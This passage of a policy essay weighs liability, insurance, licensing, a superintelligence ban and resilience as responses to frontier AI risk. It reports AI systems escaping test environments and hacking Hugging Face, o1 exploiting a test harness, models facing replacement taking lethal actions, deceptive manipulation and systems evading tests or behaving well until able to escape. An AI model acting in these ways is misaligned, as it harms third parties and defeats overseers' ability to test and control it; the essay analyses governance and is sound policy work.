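Weil thinks the rest of the case is too hard to prove. The usual route is negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Courts apply this test narrowly. If a driver hits someone with a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Likewise, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably owe nothing when someone bypasses the model's safeguards and uses the model for fraud, even if the developer's engineers expected the safeguards to fail.

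Weil would therefore apply strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. American law already applies it to some activities because they remain dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He thinks courts could extend it to building powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

Replacing negligence with strict liability would matter most where no method of control exists. Negligence means neglecting a known precaution, so where none is known there is little to sue over. Under strict liability the developer pays for the harm anyway, and if it expects to pay more than it would earn, it has a reason to wait. Economists distinguish care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. Strict liability gives developers a reason to reduce the activity when more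 care would not be enough, and it does not require any official to know how to align the model.

Strict liability is less effective at getting developers to find the missing method for aligning AI models. A developer that discovers one pays for the research, while its competitors share the benefit. Weil concedes that most developers would underinvest in such research even if they expected to pay for all the harm their systems caused. He suggests prizes and public subsidies to make up the shortfall.

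The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, is a narrower and less strict bill about hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block a company that commits or attempts such an offence, which is closer to a power to stop a laboratory than anything in Huang's proposal.

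OpenAI could hardly have claimed ignorance under such a law, because the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in measured hacking skill. A jury would have had to decide whether its barriers were reasonable. Weil's objection to negligence applies here too, because the field has no settled practice to judge them by. OpenAI's defence would have been weak in July, because its staff had seen agents get past the barriers and had then resumed testing. A developer whose state-of-the-art barriers failed without warning would have a much stronger defence, and the victim might get nothing.

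Some proposals would reduce liability instead. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so a company whose agents escaped during its own tests would presumably still have to pay.

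### The firm that cannot pay

Every version of liability assumes that the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a party that could never pay in full for the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and plans to train a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $20 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so society gains $80 billion if the developer takes the precaution. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. It declines the precaution because it would spend $20 billion to save $10 billion.

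This result holds even under strict liability and with a perfect court. The developer would make the same choice if the possible harm were $100 trillion, because other people bear any harm above $1 trillion.

The example overstates what the developer could pay, since a company's market value is not cash and would fall sharply after a disaster. The problem also arises with disasters that would not end the world. Ingham reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, an amount few companies could pay.

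### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them, but the case has also revealed that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might have hidden the flaw until it could do far more harm. Weil would add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

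Suppose the system in the example also has a 50% chance of causing a near miss, a minor incident that reveals the danger but does no costly harm, and that the same $20 billion precaution would prevent it. Assume too that the near miss and the catastrophe cannot both occur, so the developer never has to pay for a catastrophe out of assets that a near miss has already reduced.

If a court awards $180 billion for each near miss, the developer expects to pay 50% of that, or $90 billion. Adding the $10 billion it already expected to lose from the catastrophe brings its total expected loss to $100 billion, which equals the expected harm to society. The developer will spend $20 billion on the precaution because doing so now saves it $100 billion. It could also afford the award, which is less than a fifth of the company's value.

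Damages of just over $20 billion would have been enough for this precaution. With damages that low, however, the developer would refuse a precaution costing $60 billion, although society would still gain $40 billion from it. To close the gap completely, the damages must be

*D* = *p* × (*H* − *W*) / *q*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *W* the developer's worth and *q* the chance of a near miss.

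The smaller *q* is, the larger the damages must be, and if *q* is too small the developer cannot pay those either. In this example, it can pay them only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. If the chance of a near miss were only 0.5%, the damages under the formula would be $18 trillion. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss would be $5 billion from near misses and $10 billion from the catastrophe, and it would again decline to spend $20 billion. Weil describes the same limit. With 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten warnings they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

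Courts would also have to estimate *p*, and errors would distort developers' incentives. If a court put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of the true 1%, damages would fall to $18 billion. The developer's expected loss would then be $19 billion, just too little to justify the precaution. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI, puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%, but Huang told Klein that the figure had no basis in science. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such damages would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal", and that such a novel use of punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process.

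A developer might also suppress the warning instead of removing the danger. Suppose a $1 billion patch prevents the near miss but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The developer would expect to pay $11 billion in all, less than the $20 billion precaution, so it would choose the patch. Society would still face $100 billion in expected harm and would no longer get the warning.

Weil addresses this problem in a discussion beneath *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article. He says punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Under that rule, the developer gains nothing from a patch that prevents only the small harm, but it also has no new reason to take precautions against the large risk. Near-miss damages therefore work well only when the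 same precaution would prevent both the small accident and the catastrophe.

These punitive damages would also require two changes in the law. Punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to make both changes. With a statute, developers would also know about the damages before the first accident, whereas a court can only announce them in a case that has already arisen.

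### Proving who caused the harm

Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove causation, and the defendant has most of the evidence. Even OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. If a developer kept no records, or kept quiet, a victim might never find out whom to sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts sometimes cannot determine causation even in controlled medical settings, and argues that AI systems acting across many fields will leave gaps in accountability that nobody can close without thorough development records. For liability to work, regulation therefore has to require these records before an accident happens, much as Koonin proposes, and victims need a way to get them.

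Other cases have too many possible defendants. Keith reports that panellists saw particular difficulty where several parties have modified an open model, or where a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. Weil thinks the original developer of an open-weight model could plausibly be liable for harm done with an altered copy. But nobody could realistically sue that developer if publishing the model merely helped competitors catch up and one of them then rushed out a dangerous system of its own.

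Contracts can shift the cost of an AI's mistakes from the developer to its customers, who cannot retrain the model. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term would not normally bind a stranger whom the agent harms, but it does affect which company ends up paying. If customers pay, the developer loses money only when they leave or demand a lower price.

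Liability also depends on someone wanting to sue. Hugging Face has the clearest claim over the July break-in, but Nvidia now owns it, as Tom's Hardware notes. Nvidia is one of OpenAI's main suppliers and may prefer keeping OpenAI as a customer to suing it.

### Prison and the state of mind

Criminal law avoids part of the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company has too little money to pay damages. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time". Leopold believes one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost overnight. He may be right, but he gives no example of a prosecution having that effect.

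The difficulty is that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation, and an executive who does not know that agents are attacking another company does not intend that access. The panellists Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind just because its agent broke a law. They added that some statutes require only recklessness, which means ignoring a serious risk.

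Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer could be guilty if it merely had reason to know what its agent could do. That wording stops a company from escaping liability by never testing for hacking skills. But it could also make employees more careful about what they write down, because an engineer's report that agents are talking to one another would help the safety team but might also be used as evidence by a prosecutor. The law could reduce this conflict by protecting people who promptly report problems and stop the test.

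### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the developer to carry insurance instead of relying on its own money. Suppose the developer in the example must carry $2 trillion in cover. Without the precaution, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $20 billion. With the precaution, the premium would fall to nothing and the developer would also avoid its own $10 billion expected loss. The precaution costs $20 billion, so the developer would spend $20 billion to save $30 billion. It would also have to pay any premium before harm occurs, and convince an insurer with money at stake that its system is safe.

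This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and the precaution again saves the developer only $10 billion. This is an example of what economists call moral hazard, where people take less care once someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists ways for insurers to counter it, such as monitoring customers, making them bear part of each loss, and refusing cover to those that ignore safety standards. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Critics point to cases in which insurers underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information.

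Trout expects a badly designed mandate to do little good. He wants a mandate that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures, because the risk would stay with the developer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject, though he says the company did not fund the research.

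Trout and Weil disagree about how much developers should owe. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends strict but limited liability with compulsory insurance, as in American nuclear power. Weil replies that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. In the example, capping liability at $1 trillion would bring back the original problem. A higher cap would need a larger insurer, and Weil doubts that any plausible policy could cover an accident that killed a million people.

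Pricing is difficult too. Insurers usually set prices using many past losses that are mostly independent of one another. AI changes so fast that last year's losses may be a poor guide to this year's, and the panellists noted that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A single flaw could then produce claims against every developer at once. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk might refuse to cover a frontier model. If insurance were compulsory, the underwriter's refusal would stop the developer as effectively as a regulator's.

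### When nobody is left to sue

No court could award damages after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might destroy the legal system or all of the developer's assets. Government insurance would not fix this, because governments could not pay damages after extinction either, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recognises. Liability can therefore help prevent the worst outcomes only by making developers pay for accidents that people survive.

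Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for a much larger role, because liability charges developers directly for the risks they impose on others.

How often dangerous systems show warning signs matters more to this dispute than any point of law. The agents of July 2026 showed many, including several that OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in. Weil himself suggests that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce few of the small accidents on which his damages depend. He writes that if people had strong reason to expect this, they might need a government agency to approve AI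 systems in advance as a backstop, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

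## The case that only a halt would work

Some researchers and campaigners expect the kind of system Weil worries about, one that shows few warning signs before it escapes. They doubt that audits or lawsuits could make such a system safe, because its developer would not know what to do differently. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

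Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows a method for controlling a system much more capable than people.
2. A rule can make developers do only what somebody knows how to do.
3. The first serious failure of such a system may be irreversible, so developers cannot count on learning from it.

The only useful rule for developers is therefore one that stops them from building such systems. Raising compliance from 50% to 100% achieves almost nothing if the required method almost never works.

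The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, is the best-known advocate of this view. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What developers admit and what their models do

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that no method of control exists, and cites a 2023 OpenAI post in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company had no solution for "steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Developers train models partly on ratings from people who judge their answers. Once a model's work becomes too hard to judge, raters may reward work that only looks good, and training will strengthen whatever produced it.

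MIRI also collects examples of failures in existing models. In 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that changing the instructions had not worked and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

An earlier case resembles the Hugging Face break-in. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 was taking a hacking test when a bug kept one of the target servers from starting. The model scanned its surroundings and found another flaw, which let it into the program running the test. It then wrote start-up instructions that gave the model a copy of the secret file. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's agents were still breaking out of hacking tests, on a far larger scale.

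These cases show that developers cannot reliably choose how their models behave, but people could still switch all of these systems off. MIRI, which advocates a halt, also chose the examples itself, and some come from staged experiments. For example, it cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models facing replacement took actions that led to a person's death, but the researchers called their own setup artificial. However, the argument for a halt depends only on there being no known method for reliably controlling how models behave, and OpenAI still says it cannot fully rely on alignment during research, even with its current models.

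### Unknown or impossible

None of this shows that control is impossible. Leike and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI "currently" had no solution and needed scientific breakthroughs. Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their prediction to superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding.

A stronger claim is that control is impossible in principle. One argument for it starts from a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Proponents conclude that if no procedure can decide whether any given program will harm people, nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence won't.

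Rice's theorem is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while a developer has to verify only its own program and can try to build one that is easy to verify. Programmers do prove facts about particular programs. The theorem does, however, rule out training any system and then relying on a universal test to determine whether it is safe.

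If a way to control superintelligence exists but hasn't been found, a halt should end when somebody finds it, and research into control should go on in the meantime. If control is impossible, the halt should be permanent and research into control is a waste of money.

### Why testing the finished product may not work

Governments usually deal with dangerous products by testing them before sale. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) describes a process in which a company develops a product, somebody evaluates it, and it either goes on sale or goes back for more work. This approach suits cars because a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road.

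He argues that tests of a finished AI system do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. One of his examples is a simulation in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, the simulation paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed flat at first but then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there. They were simple programs that could not plan to deceive anyone, but deleting whatever failed the test was enough to favour organisms that could recognise it.

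Korzekwa also argues that AI can do serious harm before its developer sells it. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test more than three years later, supports this claim.

Some later proposals address the timing problem. OpenAI's rules call for safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, and Amodei would let the government block training as well as release. But somebody still has to judge the system from its tests. Korzekwa doesn't call for a halt. He thinks product-style rules may be useful alongside others, and says he is not sure which alternatives are viable.

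MIRI's governance team also sees some use in such rules. Its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls a Senate bill to evaluate advanced AI systems a great first step, though not enough by itself to prevent superintelligence. The team wants companies to tell the government about a system before training it and before using it internally, because it believes a superintelligence would threaten everyone even before then.

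### A licence that nobody can get

A law can halt development without containing a ban. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for prohibiting superintelligence. Dean Ball objected that a statute would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban useful systems too. He imagined a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than anyone in the debate and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not expect it to pose the dangers that worry Tegmark.

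Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could name the harms that society will not accept and make companies show independent experts that a system will not cause them. If a company could not convince the experts that it would keep a very powerful system under control, they would reject its application, and the company could reapply when it had a better case. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime instead of a ban.

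As long as nobody can meet the standard, the two have the same effect. Suppose a regulator demands proof that the chance of losing control is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and suppose each of the developer's tests faithfully represents a year of use. If the true chance were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of passing *n* independent tests in a row would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tests. The developer would therefore need some 30,000 tests without a single failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that it met the standard. Russell's limit for extinction, 1 in 100 million per year, would take about 300 million tests. These figures assume that the system behaves in tests as it would in use, which is what Ofria's organisms did not do. A fully realistic test of whether a superintelligence would escape might also let it escape.

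Ball argued that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for positive facts about a plane's parts, such as whether the material of a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that an aircraft maker has to show the government a high-level result, such as the average number of flight hours between failures, and can choose how to achieve it. But aircraft engineers can work towards that number from parts they have measured, and an AI developer has no such list of parts for a trained model. Ball's objection explains well why applicants would fail, but it isn't a reason for the regulator to approve them.

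He was more persuasive about what the regulator might do with its power. AI affects so many jobs and industries that established businesses would press for extra conditions, such as a requirement that a model not cause job losses. The licence could then block technology that poses no danger of escape.

Ball conceded that liability is a poor answer to the worst risks. But he considered such risks less likely than Tegmark did, and he doubted that any of the main laboratories would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. This offers some reassurance about release, but not about a model escaping during training or testing.

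### From a statement to a bill

The debate grew out of the Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Because it also requires public support, a working method of control would not be enough to lift the prohibition. The statement leaves open who would judge the consensus and how anyone would enforce the ban.

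Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a ban in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When Sanders announced it on September 3, 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher.

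The sponsors narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing frontier models might have qualified. The definition quoted three weeks later in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The change partly answers Ball's objection, but a system like the one he imagined might still be illegal.

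The bill combines this permanent ban with a pause and a licensing requirement. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Unless the bill makes an exception, a developer could not even retrain a released model to fix a dangerous flaw. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that after the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models.

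The bill would also ban some systems weaker than superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists the traits the bill treats as precursors of superintelligence, including evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursively self-improving. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would presumably have been illegal under this list. Courts could imprison individuals for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its assets and its right to exist. Even employees who made no decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years.

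The Senate bill, S. 5493, dates from September 23 and the House bill, H.R. 10538, from September 24. Both were still in committee in early November, when Democrats won control of both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, then urged her party to make the pause and the ban its top priority from the first day. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills.

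The prospects of the bill's sponsors are better than in September but still poor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Senate majority at 56 to 44 and says it is unclear what Congress will do about AI. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed the bill, the sponsors would need 67 votes in a full Senate to override him, including at least 11 from the minority.

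### Who would inspect a halt

Anyone who doubts that officials can judge a safety case has to explain how the same officials could enforce a halt. The best answer is that finding out whether a company is training a large model takes much less expertise than finding out whether the model is safe.

The bill's threshold suggests what inspectors would look for. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 seconds of chip time, or about 290,000 days. To finish in 100 days, a company needs about 2,900 chips, plus a building and power supply for them, all of which would be hard to hide. But the building's purpose would not be apparent from outside, as Koonin warns, so inspectors would have to go in and examine records of what the chips had been doing.

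The permanent ban would be much harder to enforce than the pause. Somebody would have to decide whether a system exceeded people across most domains or could disempower humanity, using the same uncertain tests that a licence requires. A government could avoid those tests by limiting computation to a level that keeps developers well short of superintelligence. But that limit would also stop many harmless models, and it would have the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

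A fixed limit leaves officials less discretion than a safety case does, so companies have less reason to lobby them. The Sanders–Casar bill would restore some of that discretion, and companies could lobby the department every year for a higher threshold.

### Other countries

A halt in the United States alone would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Legislation from Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, according to their release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MIRI says many experts believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy every country, including its host. On that view, no government gains by building one first.

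Whether governments would agree to stop depends on how likely they think this is. Suppose that each of two countries values having its own controlled superintelligence at 100, its rival's at −100, a superintelligence that nobody controls at −1,000 and a halt by both at zero. Let *p* be the chance that control fails. If the rival halts, a country gains by building only if

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* > 0

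which requires *p* to be below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 20% would rather halt, provided that it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to build anyway, it will build too, at least if its own entry adds nothing to the risk, because it would rather win the race than lose it. A reliable way to detect cheating could keep two such governments in a treaty. A government that puts the risk at 5% would still gain by leaving.

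MIRI's governance team therefore wants agreements that let countries verify compliance. The usual idea is to monitor hardware, since specialised chips and large data centres are harder to hide than software. Some advocates think a treaty between the United States and China would be enough for now, because only companies in those countries can afford the largest systems. Governments could register their data centres, and inspectors could compare the chips they find there with the manufacturers' sales records.

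Sales records show who bought a chip, but not necessarily who uses it. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A treaty would therefore need inspectors who could trace chips after they are sold, including in countries that had not signed it.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that inspectors would have to search more and more of the world during a halt. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though it could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. If the cost of training fell tenfold a year too, a system that needed 2,900 chips at the start of a halt would need 290 after one year, 29 after two and about 3 after three. Inspectors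 might find 2,900 chips, but they could hardly search every building that might contain three. Even if the cost fell only threefold a year, the system would need only about 107 chips after three years.

The cost of training may not fall as fast as the cost of answering questions, and a halt would probably slow its fall by stopping some of the research that makes training cheaper. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill could also lower its threshold each year. But every reduction would bring more companies and countries under the rules, which is what Hanson fears. He sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up regulating most computers and software, and he thinks that enforcing the rules across so many countries would in effect require a world government. He notes that existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge.

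He also considers "pause" a misleading word because it suggests that people will soon find reliable methods of control, which he sees little reason to expect. A halt might even delay finding them, since people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them. Ball made a similar argument in the debate, saying that somebody would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in confinement, to find out whether it was safe, and that the only group allowed to do this would hold a dangerous monopoly.

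During a halt, researchers could go on studying existing models, which already cheat and break out of test environments. How much this would help depends on whether methods that work on weaker systems also work on much stronger ones. If they do, a halt at the present level would hinder this research little. If they don't, researchers could learn only by building the dangerous system, and the first mistake might be irreversible. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would work poorly in either case, because its ban on modifying large models would also stop many experiments on controlling them.

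A reader replied to Hanson's post that extra time would be useful even without new discoveries, because companies in a hurry make careless mistakes and neglect safety measures they already know about. The reader guessed that foolish mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. OpenAI made a mistake of this kind when it let its hacking test continue after the alert of June 27, though one case isn't enough to tell how much of the total risk comes from such mistakes. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem could justify even an unreliable and damaging remedy. He thinks the key question is how likely powerful AI systems are to escape and then work together against people.

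## The case for rules that reach beyond the developer

The falling costs that worry Hanson would weaken milder rules as well as a halt. A licence or an audit binds the company that trains a model, but not a stranger who downloads a copy, a customer who connects the model to new tools, or a foreign company that builds a similar one. Some scholars therefore think even perfect regulation of a few developers would leave many systems outside anyone's control. They want rules that also reach the people who run AI systems, the institutions those systems might harm, or the agents themselves.

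### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers can prevent only some misuse of their models. Whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it and why. A criminal and a real supplier might both ask a model for the same polite email urging a customer to open an invoice. Only the attached file or the false sender makes the email an attack, and the model receives neither. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things, in a line quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024).

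A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's files and past messages, so that it could judge the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would break a basic rule of computer security, which is to give a program access only to what its task requires. It would also give attackers a new way to steal personal data.

*AI safety is not a model property* allows exceptions to its claim. It holds that developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It also accepts that such training deters casual wrongdoers. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, disagrees less than its title suggests. He argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that no blanket rule can decide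 between them.

The dispute is mostly about misuse. When an agent breaks out of a test, the cause lies in its training and the barriers around it, which the developer is best placed to address. But others can still limit the damage, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it cut off the intruders' access. A victim with weaker monitoring might have taken much longer to do so.

### How long a head start lasts

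Rules on a few developers can contain a dangerous capability only until somebody else has it. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. If open-weight models trail by four months, a law that makes every frontier developer withhold a new hacking capability gives defenders about four months to prepare. The lag in hacking may be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability.

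Regulating domestic developers does not stop foreign ones from releasing models, as an episode from the summer of 2026 shows. Benjamin Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that in June the US government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and then published its parameters. The order to Anthropic could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing a model with whatever capabilities had alarmed the government, though the episode does not prove that Kimi K3 had them.

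Theft would have much the same effect as publication. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the licence conditions would bind only the developer. A regulator cannot recall the stolen copy, although it can require better security beforehand.

Some capable models may also fall outside the law's definition. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a model trained a year after one that just met the threshold could be equally capable with only a third of the computation,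 well below the threshold.

An early version of California's SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included capable models that took little computation to train. The final version replaced that test with the $100 million minimum cost, which could only reduce the number of models covered.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that larger-scale pretraining had made AI easier to regulate. It required so many chips that only a few companies could afford it, and regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the computation and data used to train it. But one estimate puts the world's stock of usable text at around 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), and leading models already use about 15 trillion. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining is close to its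 limit, but if developers get more of their progress from other methods, regulators will find it harder to predict which models are dangerous and may have many more companies to watch.

The EU can adapt to some extent, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Caputo doubts that this will be enough if the Commission no longer knows which companies to look at. Entity-based rules could miss the same companies if those companies spend too little to be covered.

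### Defences where the harm would happen

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should spend less effort on keeping capabilities scarce and more on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that search for flaws have long outperformed people and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

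The precedent set by flaw-finding programs is weaker for agents. These programs usually leave a person to work out what to do with a flaw, whereas OpenAI's agents found ways into Hugging Face and used them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They want AI-assisted security testing for these institutions and rewards for people who find flaws in their systems. To guard against biological attacks, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and governments to track dangerous materials.

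Possible victims and suppliers would therefore do most of the work, with public funding. A DNA company that ignored a screening law could lose its right to trade. Hospitals are harder to punish because a fine would leave them with even less to spend on security, so the Knight Institute essay relies mainly on funding and rewards.

Defences such as patched servers work against criminals, stolen models and escaped agents alike, whether or not anyone has found a way to align AI. Licensing that relies on few developers being able to train powerful models could fail everywhere at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train them.

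Getting governments to act would be difficult. Congress would have to pass laws and provide funding, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of institutions would have to improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for its competence at such things. They think this is why restrictions on AI companies look attractive, since a president can impose some of them alone. But it also means their plan depends more on government than the one they oppose.

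Critics doubt that resilience would hold against much more capable systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. The disagreement is largely about what future AI will be like. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to remain a tool that people and institutions can manage, while their critics expect systems that could outwit the defenders.

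### Barten's argument

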